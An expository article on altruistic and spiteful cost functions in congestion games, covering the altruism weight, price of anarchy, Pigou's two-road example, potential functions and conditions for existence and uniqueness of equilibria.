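# Altruistic Cost Functions in Games: Equilibria Between Selfish Play and the Social Optimum

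## What happens to a game when each player also counts the total cost?

In game theory, an altruistic cost function describes a player who minimises a mixture of her own cost and the total cost to all players. A driver, for example, chooses her route by her own travel time and also, usually with less weight, by the delay she causes to everyone else on the road. The weight on the total cost is a number, α. At α = 0 the player is selfish and minimises only her own cost. At α = 1 she minimises only the group's total. If α is negative she is spiteful, and will accept a higher cost herself to make others worse off. Economists and computer scientists use these cost functions to study behaviour between selfish play and the best outcome for the group, mostly in models of traffic and computer networks.

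In many games, the total cost falls when players care more about it, as one would expect, but in some it does not. Understanding why requires a fairly exact idea of what the players are minimising.

### Costs, equilibria and the optimum

A game has n players. Each player i chooses a strategy from a set of her own, for instance one of the routes from her home to her office. A list with one strategy for every player is a strategy profile, s, and the profile determines what everybody pays. The own cost of player i, C_i(s), is the cost she really bears, such as the minutes she spends on the road. The total cost C(s) is the sum of all the own costs; many authors call it the social cost. (Part of the literature speaks of payoffs that players maximise. A change of sign turns one language into the other.)

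A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can lower her cost by changing only her own strategy. A social optimum is a profile with the lowest possible total cost, even if some players could lower their own costs by deviating from it. The usual measure of the gap between the two is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal, and a value of 4/3 means that the worst equilibrium has a total cost one third above the optimum. Researchers often quote the largest value over a whole family of games, which may be much higher than the value for a particular road network.

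Most of the results concern congestion games. Here the strategies are sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and each resource has a cost function c that does not fall as the load on it rises. If the load is x, every user pays c(x) per unit of traffic, so the resource adds x·c(x) to the total cost. The games come in three versions that differ in the size of the players:

- In an atomic game there are finitely many players and each must choose one route. When one of them moves, the others notice.
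- In a splittable game there are still finitely many players, but each controls a quantity of traffic and may divide it among several routes, as a haulage company can.
- In a nonatomic game the players form a continuum. Each is negligible, and only the movement of a whole group of them changes the load on a road.

The distinction looks like a technicality, but the effect of altruism depends on it heavily.

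### The perceived cost

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give player i the perceived cost

(1 − α)·C_i(s) + α·C(s).

Since C is C_i plus everyone else's own cost, the terms in C_i add up to (1 − α)C_i + αC_i = C_i, and what remains is

C_i(s) + α·(the sum of the other players' own costs).

So the weight on the total is also the rate at which a player trades her own cost against the cost to others. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) uses both forms, and the second is generally easier to reason with. Suppose a change of route would add 3 minutes to a driver's trip and save the other drivers 10 minutes in total. She changes route if 3 is less than 10α, that is, if her weight α exceeds 0.3. An equilibrium at weight α is a Nash equilibrium of the game played with perceived costs, so no player can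 lower her perceived cost by changing only her own strategy.

Because the test is linear in α, a profile that is an equilibrium at two different weights is also an equilibrium at every weight between them.

The price of anarchy still uses real costs, not perceived ones. When all players share one weight α, real and perceived costs give the same ratio, because the perceived costs sum to (1 − α + αn)·C, a fixed multiple of the total cost, and the multiple cancels. An altruist also counts the other players' own costs, not their perceived costs. This distinction hardly matters for two players. If each minimised her own cost plus a times the other's perceived cost, with a between −1 and 1, substituting one equation into the other would give player 1 a perceived cost of (C_1 + a·C_2)/(1 − a²), which ranks profiles exactly as C_1 + a·C_2 does.

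C does not have to be a sum in the first formula. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) lets players give weight to any quantity that depends on everyone's actions, such as the level of a public good. But C must be the sum of the players' costs for the second formula to hold and for α to be interpreted as concern for other people.

Authors also put the weight on different scales, so their theorems can be compared only after conversion to a common one. Much later work builds on the 2010 results of Caragiannis and colleagues on atomic games, in which the player minimises (1 − ξ)C_i + ξ(C − C_i). Dividing by 1 − ξ leaves C_i plus ξ/(1 − ξ) times the others' costs, so α = ξ/(1 − ξ) and ξ = α/(1 + α). Their halfway point, ξ = 1/2, is complete altruism, α = 1, and above it players give each other person's cost more weight than their own. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of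 Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) points out that other authors leave the selfish term with a factor of 1. Work on spiteful bidders in auctions uses another scale, but dividing by the coefficient of the selfish term converts all of them to α.

| What the player minimises | α equals | Where α = 1 lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1 − ξ)C_i + ξ(C − C_i) | ξ/(1 − ξ) | at ξ = 1/2 |
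| C_i + βC | β/(1 + β) | only in the limit of very large β |
| C_i + β(C − C_i) | β | at β = 1 |
| (1 − β)C_i − β(C − C_i) | −β/(1 − β) | nowhere for β between 0 and 1 (spite) |

### Players too small to matter

In an atomic game, a player can directly count her effect on the total cost. If she becomes the x-th driver on a road, her own cost is c(x), and she raises the cost of each of the other x − 1 drivers by c(x) − c(x − 1). She gives their added cost weight α, so the road's perceived cost to her is c(x) + α(x − 1)(c(x) − c(x − 1)).

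This definition does not work as written when there is a continuum of drivers. A single driver has no effect on the total cost C, so the term αC is a constant to her. She would behave selfishly at every weight α below 1 and have no preference among routes at α = 1.

Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, avoided the problem by having each user count the increase in travel time that she causes for others, measured at the margin. The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues derives the same rule as a limit of finite games, which makes it look much less like a trick. Give every driver a small size δ, and let one of them join a road and bring the load up to y. Her own cost is δ·c(y). The rest of the traffic on that road has size y − δ and pays c(y) − c(y − δ) more per unit, which is roughly δ·c′(y), where c′ is the slope of the cost function. The harm to others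 is then about δ·y·c′(y). Both quantities are proportional to δ. She is tiny and slows each person by a tiny amount, but she slows a great many people, and so the harm she does stays comparable to the cost she bears. Dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the perceived cost of a road with load y:

c(y) + α·y·c′(y).

At α = 1 this is c(y) + y·c′(y), the derivative of y·c(y). Economists call this derivative the marginal social cost, the rate at which total cost rises as use of the road increases.

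Chen and colleagues also offer a psychological interpretation, in which people often excuse themselves from doing the right thing because one person makes no difference, while an altruist asks, "What would happen if everyone acted the way I do?" But the derivative measures the effect of a thin extra slice of traffic taking the road, which can be quite different from the effect of everybody taking it. Milchtaich's congestion paper gives an interpretation closer to the mathematics, in which the individual imagines a small but representative share of the population adopting her strategy. The limit argument doesn't depend on either interpretation.

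The term y·c′(y) is also the toll that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, which charges each road user the cost she imposes on the others. A selfish driver who pays this toll on top of her travel time faces c(y) + y·c′(y), the same cost that an altruist of weight 1 perceives. If the authority charges only a fraction α of the toll, she faces c(y) + α·y·c′(y) and behaves like an altruist of weight α. The same holds if she pays the full toll but cares about money only α times as much as about time. Every theorem about negligible altruists therefore also applies to selfish drivers under partial tolls, so the theorems are useful even to someone who doubts that motorists care about strangers. The total cost C still counts only travel time, since the toll is money that somebody else receives.

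Chen and colleagues note one limit to the equivalence. The toll that matches altruism changes with the actual traffic, while Pigou's scheme sets the toll once, at the level for the optimal load.

### Pigou's two roads

The smallest useful example also goes back to Pigou. One unit of traffic has to get from one place to another by two roads, and each driver is a negligible share of that traffic. The first road takes time t when a share t of the drivers uses it. The second always takes time 1, however many drivers use it.

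Selfish drivers all take the first road. As long as anyone is on the second road, the first takes less than 1, so nobody has a reason to stay on the slower road. Everyone's travel time is then 1, and the total cost is 1.

Now let every driver have weight α between 0 and 1. The first road has c(t) = t and slope 1, so its perceived cost is t + αt = (1 + α)t. The second road has slope 0, because an extra driver there delays no one, and its perceived cost stays at 1. Drivers spread out until the two are equal, at

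t = 1/(1 + α).

The total cost is t·t for the first road plus 1 − t for the second, or 1 − t(1 − t). Putting in the equilibrium share gives

C = 1 − α/(1 + α)².

| Weight α | Share on the first road | Total cost | Total cost divided by the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 1.037 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Drivers who give full weight to the total cost reach the optimum, which splits the traffic evenly and costs 0.75. A quarter of full altruism already achieves 64 per cent of the possible saving, and half achieves 89 per cent. The gains shrink because the saving, t(1 − t), is flat near its maximum, so the last few drivers who leave the crowded road hardly change the total.

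Drivers do not share the saving equally. In equilibrium the two roads have the same perceived cost but different real costs. At full weight, half the drivers travel for 0.5 and the other half for 1. Those on the slow road have the same cost as under selfish play, and everyone else gains. Spite does not change the selfish outcome, because all the drivers are already on the first road and a negative weight only makes that road more attractive.

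In the same example, the two kinds of toll give different total costs when the authority charges only half the full rate. At the optimal load of 1/2, Pigou's toll is 1/2. If the authority fixes the toll at half of that, 0.25, drivers spread out until t + 0.25 = 1, so three quarters of them take the first road and the total cost is 0.8125. Half of a toll that varies with traffic gives a total cost of 0.778, as in the table. At the full rate, both tolls produce the optimum.

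Players who can split their traffic between these two roads behave as if they were partly altruistic. Suppose two companies each route half of the traffic and care only about their own cost. Each company takes into account that sending more traffic onto the first road slows its own vehicles there. At equilibrium, two thirds of the traffic uses the first road, the same share as with negligible drivers of weight 0.5. With N equal companies of weight α, the share on the first road is 1/(1 + 1/N + α(1 − 1/N)). A single company (N = 1) reaches the optimum without any altruism, and as N grows the share approaches 1/(1 + α).

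### Full weight does not guarantee the optimum

Players of weight 1 all want the lowest total cost. They reach it on Pigou's roads, but they need not reach it in other games. Suppose two players each choose left or right. If both choose left, each bears a cost of 1; if both choose right, each bears 2; and if they choose differently, each bears 3. The two players always bear the same cost, so their interests coincide completely.

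The social optimum is for both players to choose left, with a total cost of 2. Both choosing right is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 4, because a player who switches to left alone raises her own cost from 2 to 3. Altruism does not remove this worse equilibrium. The two players' own costs are always equal, so each player's perceived cost is (1 + α) times her own cost, and for every weight α above −1 she ranks the outcomes as a selfish player would. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 at both weight 0 and weight 1.

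Players who count the total cost can still get stuck at a worse outcome because they don't coordinate. An equilibrium rules out only the improvements that one player can make alone. When both play right, the total cost is 4. It falls to 2 only if both switch together. If either switches alone, it rises to 6, so even an altruistic player has no reason to switch first.

The optimum is always an equilibrium at weight 1, since no change by one player or several can lower the total cost from there. The best equilibrium at weight 1 is therefore optimal, but the worst may not be. On Pigou's roads, even the worst is optimal because the total cost is a convex function of the share t, so if no small shift of traffic lowers it, no larger shift does either.

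In congestion games with atomic players, an equilibrium can fail to minimize the total cost even when every player counts it. In an example from Milchtaich, two drivers travel from an origin to a destination, either by a direct road or through a halfway point, with a choice of two roads on each leg. On each leg, one road costs t² per driver when t drivers use it and the other costs 3t. The direct road costs 5t. In one equilibrium, one driver takes the t² road and then the 3t road, while the other takes the 3t road and then the t² road. They never share a road, so each has a cost of 4 and the total is 8. The total would be 7 if one driver took the direct road, at a cost of 5, and the other took both t² roads, at a cost of 2.

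To get from the first arrangement to the second, one driver has to switch to the direct road, which by itself raises the total to 9. Only then can the other move onto the road she has left free. Two drivers who care only about the total will therefore stay at 8. The first arrangement is also an equilibrium for selfish drivers. Because the test is linear in the weight, it is therefore an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1. In some families of atomic games, the worst-case price of anarchy even rises with the weight.

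### Where the model comes from

The idea is much older than the theory of congestion games. Milchtaich's paper on altruism and spite traces the weight to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 called it a coefficient of effective sympathy. Edgeworth considered two parties bargaining over a contract, each maximising her own utility plus a fraction of the other's. As the fractions grow, the range of settlements they might reach narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. This is a simple case of the same interpolation between selfish play and the social optimum, except that the bargainers settle jointly and so have no coordination problem.

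Hamilton's rule, developed separately in biology in the 1960s, has the same form as the driver's test above, with relatedness in place of α. It predicts that an animal will help a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings.

The model entered modern economics through laboratory experiments. Chen and colleagues credit the first published suggestion they know of to Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of experiments in which people can pay into a common pool, though Edgeworth's claim is a century older. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, tried to measure the weights. In Levine's model, a player adds to her own payoff each opponent's payoff multiplied by (a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ), where a_i is her own coefficient,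 a_j is the opponent's, and both lie strictly between −1 and 1. The parameter λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much her concern depends on how kind she believes the opponent to be. When λ = 0, the weight is a_i, as in the model with fixed α.

Levine found that data from ultimatum games went against λ = 0. In these games, one player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often rejected ungenerous proposals, and Levine used the rejection rate to infer how much spite the population contained. But proposers come from the same population, and with that much fixed spite they should have demanded much more than the 50 to 60 per cent they usually asked for. This suggests that people adjust their weights to the person they are playing with.

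That is a serious objection to a fixed α as a description of behaviour, and theorists who use it mostly concede the point. Chen and colleagues say they want qualitative insight into how altruism affects outcomes and do not expect a linear formula to predict anyone's behaviour accurately. Milchtaich defends the formula by arguing that the surprising effects already appear at weights very close to zero, where it may be a fair approximation to more complicated preferences. The objection is also weaker when α is interpreted as a toll, because the authority sets it. And if all players have the same coefficient a and know it, Levine's expression equals a for any value of λ.

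In 2008, Chen and Kempe took the step from describing people to bounding the cost of their equilibria. They applied the weight to nonatomic traffic on arbitrary networks and let it be negative or vary between drivers. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) extended the mixture of personal and social cost to games with finitely many players, each large enough to change the total on her own.

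## Do equilibria always exist, and what function do they minimise?

Some games have no stable outcome at any weight below 1. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a unit from the other if the coins match, and loses a unit if they don't. Whatever the coins show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The total cost is always zero, so at weight α each player's perceived cost is (1 − α) times her own cost. When α is below 1, she therefore has the same preferences as a selfish player. At α = 1 every perceived cost is zero, so every profile is an equilibrium.

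If players may randomise, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, including those with perceived costs. The harder question is whether a pure equilibrium exists, in which each player settles on one strategy. Congestion games always have one when all players have the same weight, but may not when weights differ.

### Equal weights

Selfish congestion games have pure equilibria because they have a potential function, a single function P of the strategy profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever she alone changes strategy. Suppose player i switches, and write Δ for the change that results. Since ΔC_i = ΔP, her perceived cost changes by

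(1 − α)ΔC_i + αΔC = (1 − α)ΔP + αΔC = Δ[(1 − α)P + αC].

The function (1 − α)P + αC is therefore a potential for the game at weight α. The argument requires every player to have the same α, but α can be negative and C does not have to be a sum.

A finite game has finitely many profiles, so this potential function reaches its minimum at one or more of them. No player can lower her perceived cost by changing only her own strategy at such a profile, so it is a pure equilibrium. Players can also find an equilibrium without coordination if they move one at a time, each making any change that lowers her perceived cost. Every such move lowers the potential, so no profile recurs and the process must stop, which can only happen at an equilibrium.

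The players lower a function that changes linearly from P to C as α rises from 0 to 1. Selfish players act as if they were jointly minimising P, although none of them cares about it. Their equilibria can be wasteful because P and C rank profiles differently.

In a finite game, an equilibrium is a profile from which no single player can lower the potential, but it may not minimise the potential over all profiles. In the earlier example of two drivers with a direct road and a halfway point, neither equilibrium puts both drivers on the same road. P and C are therefore equal at each equilibrium, and the potential is 8 at one and 7 at the other, whatever the weight. Global minimisers are easier to compare across weights than equilibria in general, and much of the work on whether altruism lowers the total cost involves finding games where every equilibrium is a global minimiser.

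### The potential of a congestion game

Robert Rosenthal found the potential P of a selfish congestion game in 1973. A resource with x users contributes c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x), as if the users had arrived one by one and each had incurred the cost at the moment she arrived. P is the sum of these contributions over all resources. When a driver moves from a road with x users to one that had y users, P loses the term c(x), which was her cost on the old road, and gains c(y + 1), which is her cost on the new one.

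The total cost has the same form. Define the discrete marginal social cost of the t-th user as

MC(t) = t·c(t) − (t − 1)·c(t − 1),

the amount by which her arrival raises the total cost of the resource. Adding MC(1) to MC(x) gives x·c(x), because all the intermediate terms cancel. The potential at weight α is therefore Rosenthal's sum with each cost c(t) replaced by

(1 − α)·c(t) + α·MC(t).

This is another way of writing the atomic driver's perceived cost of a road.

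Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads. The first has a cost of t per driver when t drivers use it, so MC(t) = 2t − 1, and the second always has a cost of 10.5. Selfish drivers all take the first road, since their cost there is only 10 even when all ten use it. At α = 0.5 the replacement cost on the first road is 1.5t − 0.5, which is 10 for the seventh driver and 11.5 for the eighth, so seven drivers take it. At α = 1 the replacement cost is 9 for the fifth driver and 11 for the sixth, so five take it. The total cost falls from 100 to 80.5 and then to 77.5, which is the optimum.

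Milchtaich notes that the game at weight α is generally not a congestion game on these roads, because an altruist's perceived cost includes delays on roads she never uses. But it has the same potential as the congestion game with the replacement costs. In that game, a player's cost differs from her perceived cost by α times the others' total cost if she did not travel. Her choices don't affect that amount, so she ranks her options identically in both games, and the two games have the same equilibria.

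Improvement steps are guaranteed to end, but in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik point out that their number can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even when costs are linear. Finding an equilibrium by any method is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of local search problems with no known fast general algorithm.

One example in the paper also shows that altruism need not help players reach an equilibrium faster. Each player is a node in a network and chooses one of two sides. Every link has a weight, which is added to the cost of both players it connects if they are on the same side. A player who switches sides changes the others' total cost by exactly as much as her own. Altruists therefore take the same long paths to equilibrium as selfish players, whatever their altruism weights from 0 to 1 and whether or not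 those weights are equal.

### When weights differ

If player i has her own weight α_i, her moves lower (1 − α_i)P + α_i·C, which is a different function for each weight. One player's improvement can raise the function that another is lowering, so the players may keep changing strategies forever.

Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with four drivers and two identical roads. Each driver on a road has a cost of 4 if one driver uses it, 8 if two do, 9 if three do and 11 if all four do. Three of the drivers are selfish and the fourth has weight 1.

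With two drivers on each road, each driver's cost is 8 and the total is 32. The selfish drivers stay, since moving would raise their cost to 9. The altruist moves, because having three drivers on one road and one on the other lowers the total to 3·9 + 4 = 31. A selfish driver on the crowded road then switches to reduce her cost from 9 to 8, and the roads are even again. If all four share a road, each selfish driver wants to leave. Therefore, no pure equilibrium exists. This can happen even if the altruist is only partly altruistic. Her move raises her own cost by 1 and lowers the others' total cost by 2, so any weight above 0.5 is enough.

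This game has no equilibrium because of the shape of the cost function. The second driver on a road adds 12 to the total cost and the third adds only 11, so the altruist prefers to join the busier road while selfish drivers avoid it. An equilibrium would exist if all four drivers were the same type. Selfish drivers would split two and two, and altruists three and one.

Convex cost functions, which rise at least as fast at high loads as at low ones, rule this out. The marginal social cost then never falls as the load grows, so every player, whatever her weight between 0 and 1, finds a resource less attractive the more people use it. This guarantees a pure equilibrium when each strategy is a single resource, even if different players can choose from different resources. The proof uses a 1996 theorem by Milchtaich on games in which each player has her own cost functions. Ackermann, Röglin and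 Vöcking later extended it to matroid games, where a player picks a bundle, such as any three servers from a list, and can get from any bundle to a better one by swapping one resource at a time. In all these games an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the game's size.

Routes through a network don't have this swapping property, and convexity is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium there. A small game inside one of Hoefer and Skopalik's proofs is a counterexample. When t drivers use a road, each incurs a cost of 2.4t² on road A or t² on road B. Two selfish drivers always use B. A third selfish driver takes either A and then B, or a private road that costs 18.5. An altruist of weight 1 takes either B alone, or A followed by a stretch that costs 17.

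| Third selfish driver | Altruist | Third driver's cost | Total cost | Who moves next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | B | 18.4 | 66.4 | the altruist, to A |
| A and B | A | 18.6 | 63.2 | the selfish driver, to the private road |
| private road | A | 18.5 | 45.9 | the altruist, to B |
| private road | B | 18.5 | 45.5 | the selfish driver, to A and B |

The last row leads back to the first. In that step the selfish driver lowers her own cost by 0.1 and raises the total cost by 20.9. Two steps later she returns to the private road, again gaining 0.1.

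Hoefer and Skopalik give a quick test for whether a pure equilibrium exists in games where all players choose one resource from the same list. It works for any cost functions, as long as the number of different weights is fixed. If every player is either selfish or fully altruistic, a profile is an equilibrium if the highest cost any selfish player has is no more than the lowest cost she could have after moving, and the same holds for the altruists with marginal social costs in place of costs. The algorithm tries every possible combination of these four numbers. For each combination, it goes through the resources in turn and records how many players of each type could still be left to place. It also finds the equilibria with the lowest and highest total cost.

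Outside this class, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast general test would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is true even when each player chooses a single resource, if players have different lists of allowed resources and some costs are concave, meaning they rise ever more slowly. It is also true in networks where all players have the same origin and destination and the costs are linear or quadratic. Both proofs combine a logical formula with a game that has no equilibrium, so its players keep switching strategies in a cycle. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the players who represent its variables do not use one of the resources, and this breaks the cycle. Otherwise the cycle continues. An algorithm that could determine whether the combined game has an equilibrium could therefore also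 determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Linear costs

With linear costs, c(x) = ax + b, pure equilibria exist for every mixture of weights and every set of strategies. Hoefer and Skopalik call this perhaps surprising, because congestion games in which each player has their own arbitrary linear costs need not have a potential. The result holds because altruists' costs have a special form, and the proof is only a few lines long.

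The marginal social cost of the t-th user is now

MC(t) = at² + bt − a(t − 1)² − b(t − 1) = 2(at + b) − (a + b) = 2c(t) − c(1).

Adding this up over all users and all resources gives

C = 2P − (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n),

where k_i is the sum of c(1) over the resources that player i uses. It is what her strategy would cost her if she had every resource to herself, so it depends on her own choice and on nobody else's.

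When player i alone switches, only k_i changes among these terms, and ΔP = (ΔC + Δk_i)/2. Her perceived cost therefore changes by

(1 − α_i)ΔP + α_iΔC = ½(1 + α_i)·[ΔC + ((1 − α_i)/(1 + α_i))·Δk_i].

The expression in square brackets is the change in

Ψ = C + the sum over all players j of ((1 − α_j)/(1 + α_j))·k_j,

because when i moves, the terms of the other players stay as they are. So each player's perceived cost changes by a fixed positive multiple, ½(1 + α_i), of the change in one common function. Such a function is a weighted potential. The players disagree about how much a move matters but never about which moves are improvements in Ψ, so improvement steps end and a pure equilibrium exists. The theorem covers weights from 0 to 1, though the algebra works for any weight above −1.

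Ψ is also what a mixed population minimises. It equals the total cost plus a share of each player's solo cost. The share is 1 for a selfish player, 1/3 for a player with weight 0.5, and 0 for a full altruist. If all weights equal α, Ψ is (1 − α)P + αC multiplied by 2/(1 + α).

The derivation fails for quadratic costs. If c(t) = t², then MC(t) = 3t² − 3t + 1 = 3c(t) − (3t − 1). The leftover term, 3t − 1, now depends on how many others use the road, so no player controls it alone.

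The same method works in any game where C is a fixed positive multiple of P plus terms that each depend on one player's choice. In scheduling, for example, each player picks a machine for her task and wants the task finished early, and each machine divides its time equally among its unfinished tasks. Tasks of 1, 2 and 3 hours on one machine finish after 3, 5 and 6 hours, for a total of 14. If the machine ran the shortest task first, they would finish after 1, 3 and 6 hours, for a total of 10. The time-sharing total is always twice the shortest-first total minus the hours of work, here 20 minus 6, and the shortest-first total is the potential of the time-sharing game. A pure equilibrium therefore exists for any mixture of weights, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one in this game. If the machines instead run the shortest task first, a potential may not exist once altruists are present,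 even with four players and two identical machines.

Linear costs no longer guarantee an equilibrium when players differ in size and an altruist gives every player's cost equal weight. Suppose that there are two roads, and each vehicle's cost is the total size of the vehicles on its road. A lorry has size 10, an altruist's van has size 5, and three cars have size 1 each. The lorry and the cars have selfish drivers. The lorry driver always prefers the road without the van, and the car drivers always prefer the road without the lorry, so in any equilibrium the van and the cars must share a road. Those four vehicles then have a cost of 8 each and the lorry has a cost of 10, a total of 42. If the van joins the lorry, those two have a cost of 15 each and the cars have a cost of 3 each, a total of 39. The altruist therefore prefers to move, so no equilibrium exists.

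If the altruist weights each vehicle's delay by its size, she stays where she is, because the total cost is 8·8 + 10·10 = 164 if she stays and 15·15 + 3·3 = 234 if she moves. With that total cost, a weighted potential exists for every mixture of weights. Hoefer and Skopalik leave open whether equal weights would guarantee a potential when every vehicle's delay counts once, regardless of size. The two-line argument doesn't settle this, because a game with players of different sizes has only a weighted potential even when the players are selfish.

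### Divisible traffic and negligible players

Pure equilibria are easier to guarantee when strategies vary continuously. A 1952 theorem due to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees one if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and her perceived cost is continuous and is convex in her own strategy. The players can have different weights, and the game need not have a potential. It is not enough for a player's own cost to be convex in her strategy, because her perceived cost also includes the others' costs, which need not be convex in her strategy.

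Splittable congestion games with convex cost functions pass the test for any mixture of weights from 0 to 1, since both a company's own cost and the cost it causes others are convex in the traffic it sends. With linear costs and equal weights there is also a potential. If company i sends x_i over a road with total load x, Milchtaich's formula for that road's part of it is

½a·[(1 + α)x² + (1 − α)(x_1² + … + x_n²)] + bx.

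For α between −1 and 1 this function is convex, so the equilibria are exactly its global minimisers. On Pigou's two roads with N equal companies, minimising the function gives the same share on the first road as before.

With negligible players, Rosenthal's sum becomes an integral. The potential is the sum over all roads of the area under the perceived cost c(t) + α·t·c′(t) from zero to the actual load. On Pigou's roads it is (1 + α)t²/2 + 1 − t, which is lowest at the equilibrium share found earlier. Chen and colleagues show that for equal weights the equilibria are exactly the minimisers of this function if x·c(x) is convex on every road. In ordinary road networks, an algorithm can find them in polynomial time. If the function is strictly convex, only one set of loads minimises it.

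*Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* shows that negligible players with different weights always have an equilibrium, even when there are infinitely many weights. The four drivers cycled because a single driver was large enough to overshoot. In a continuum, part of a group can move while the rest stay, so the movement can stop as soon as moving brings no further gain.

The proof uses a theorem by Andreu Mas-Colell on games with a continuum of players, which shows that an equilibrium exists without giving a way to find it. Chen and colleagues knew of no algorithm even for two different weights. *Nash Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Multiple Populations and Origins–Destinations* (Colombo, Giuzzi and Marcellini, 2025) proves that an equilibrium exists when each of several populations has its own origin, destination and travel costs. The costs need only be continuous and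 may be unbounded.

For one family of cost functions the computational gap has since closed. Brown (2022), in *Providing Slowdown Information to Improve Selfish Routing*, considers roads with costs a·x^d + b, where a and b may vary from road to road but the power d is the same everywhere. A driver of weight α perceives (1 + dα)·a·x^d + b. Dividing by 1 + dα doesn't change her preferences and leaves

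a·x^d + b/(1 + dα).

All drivers now agree about the part of the cost that depends on traffic. They differ only about the fixed part, which depends just on a driver's own route. The same separation occurs in the linear atomic case, and it again gives a weighted potential, this time a convex one that standard methods can minimise.

The atomic game with roads A and B belongs to this family, with d = 2. Its four drivers can keep switching roads in a cycle forever. If a continuum of drivers uses the same roads, with any mixture of weights from 0 to 1, an equilibrium exists and is easy to compute with Brown's potential.

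## When is there only one equilibrium?

If a game has several equilibria at the same weight α, its total cost depends on which one the players reach. The two drivers in the earlier example can settle at a total cost of 8 or 7, whatever their weight. If there is only one equilibrium at each weight, the total cost is a function of α, and we can ask whether it falls as α rises.

When strategies vary continuously, a fairly simple two-part condition ensures that there is only one equilibrium at every weight between selfish play and the social optimum. One part concerns the selfish game and the other concerns the total cost.

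### A general condition

Suppose each player's strategy is a list of numbers, such as the traffic that a haulage company sends down each road. Suppose also that each player's set of strategies is closed, bounded and convex (so any average of two strategies is also a strategy), and that all costs are differentiable.

Let F_i(x) be the gradient of player i's own cost with respect to her own strategy, at the profile x. It records how her cost changes if she alone does a little more of something. Stacking F_1, …, F_n gives one long list, F(x), of the players' own marginal costs. The gradient of the total cost, ∇C(x), has the same length, and its i-th part records how the total changes when player i changes her strategy. The stacked marginal perceived costs at weight α are therefore

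F^α(x) = (1 − α)F(x) + α∇C(x).

At an equilibrium x, no player can lower her perceived cost by moving slightly towards another of her strategies y_i. This means that F^α_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0, where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Summing over the players gives the first-order condition

F^α(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every profile y.

F is monotone if (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is never negative, and strictly monotone if this product is positive whenever x and y differ. For one player choosing one number, F is monotone if her marginal cost never falls as she increases that number. With several players, the condition also limits how strongly their choices can affect each other's marginal costs. The gradient ∇C is monotone exactly when C is convex.

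If F is strictly monotone and C is convex, the game has exactly one equilibrium at every weight 0 ≤ α < 1. If C is strictly convex, the same is true at α = 1.

To prove it, suppose that x and y are both equilibria at weight α. The first-order condition at x gives F^α(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0, and the condition at y gives F^α(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding them gives

(F^α(x) − F^α(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0.

By the definition of F^α, the left side equals

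(1 − α)(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) + α(∇C(x) − ∇C(y))·(x − y).

If x and y differ and α is below 1, the first term is positive because F is strictly monotone, and the second is not negative because C is convex. Their sum is then positive, which contradicts the requirement that it be zero or less, so x and y must be the same profile. At α = 1 only the second term remains, and it is positive for different x and y if C is strictly convex.

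If F is monotone, an equilibrium also exists. Each player's own cost is then convex in her own strategy, and so is C, so the theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan applies.

If C is convex but not strictly convex, there may be several equilibria at α = 1. They all minimise C, for the same reason as on Pigou's roads.

The equilibrium also varies continuously with α when α is below 1. If a sequence of weights approaches α, any limit of the corresponding equilibria satisfies the first-order condition at α, which only one profile satisfies.

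### Rosen's version

The uniqueness argument applies a theorem from Rosen (1965), *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, to perceived costs. Rosen writes in terms of payoffs, so strict monotonicity appears there as a form of strict concavity. Rosen also shows that if players keep adjusting their strategies in the direction that improves their own payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

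Rosen's condition is more general than strict monotonicity, because it allows each player a positive weight r_i of her own. It requires

r_1(F_1(x) − F_1(y))·(x_1 − y_1) + … + r_n(F_n(x) − F_n(y))·(x_n − y_n) > 0

whenever x and y differ. These player weights have nothing to do with altruism. They only rescale the players' costs, and a player whose costs are all multiplied by 3 still makes the same choices.

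Rescaling is useful when influence runs mostly one way. Suppose player 1's marginal cost is x_1 + 3x_2 − 1 and player 2's is x_2 − 1. Player 2's marginal cost doesn't depend on x_1, so there is only one equilibrium. But F is not monotone, because if x_1 rises by 1 and x_2 falls by 1, the sum in the definition is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. With r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 3, the sum is positive for every nonzero change.

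In an altruistic game, one has to rescale the players' perceived costs rather than their own costs. Multiplying a player's own cost by 3 before mixing it with the total cost would also triple that player's contribution to the total, which everyone else cares about.

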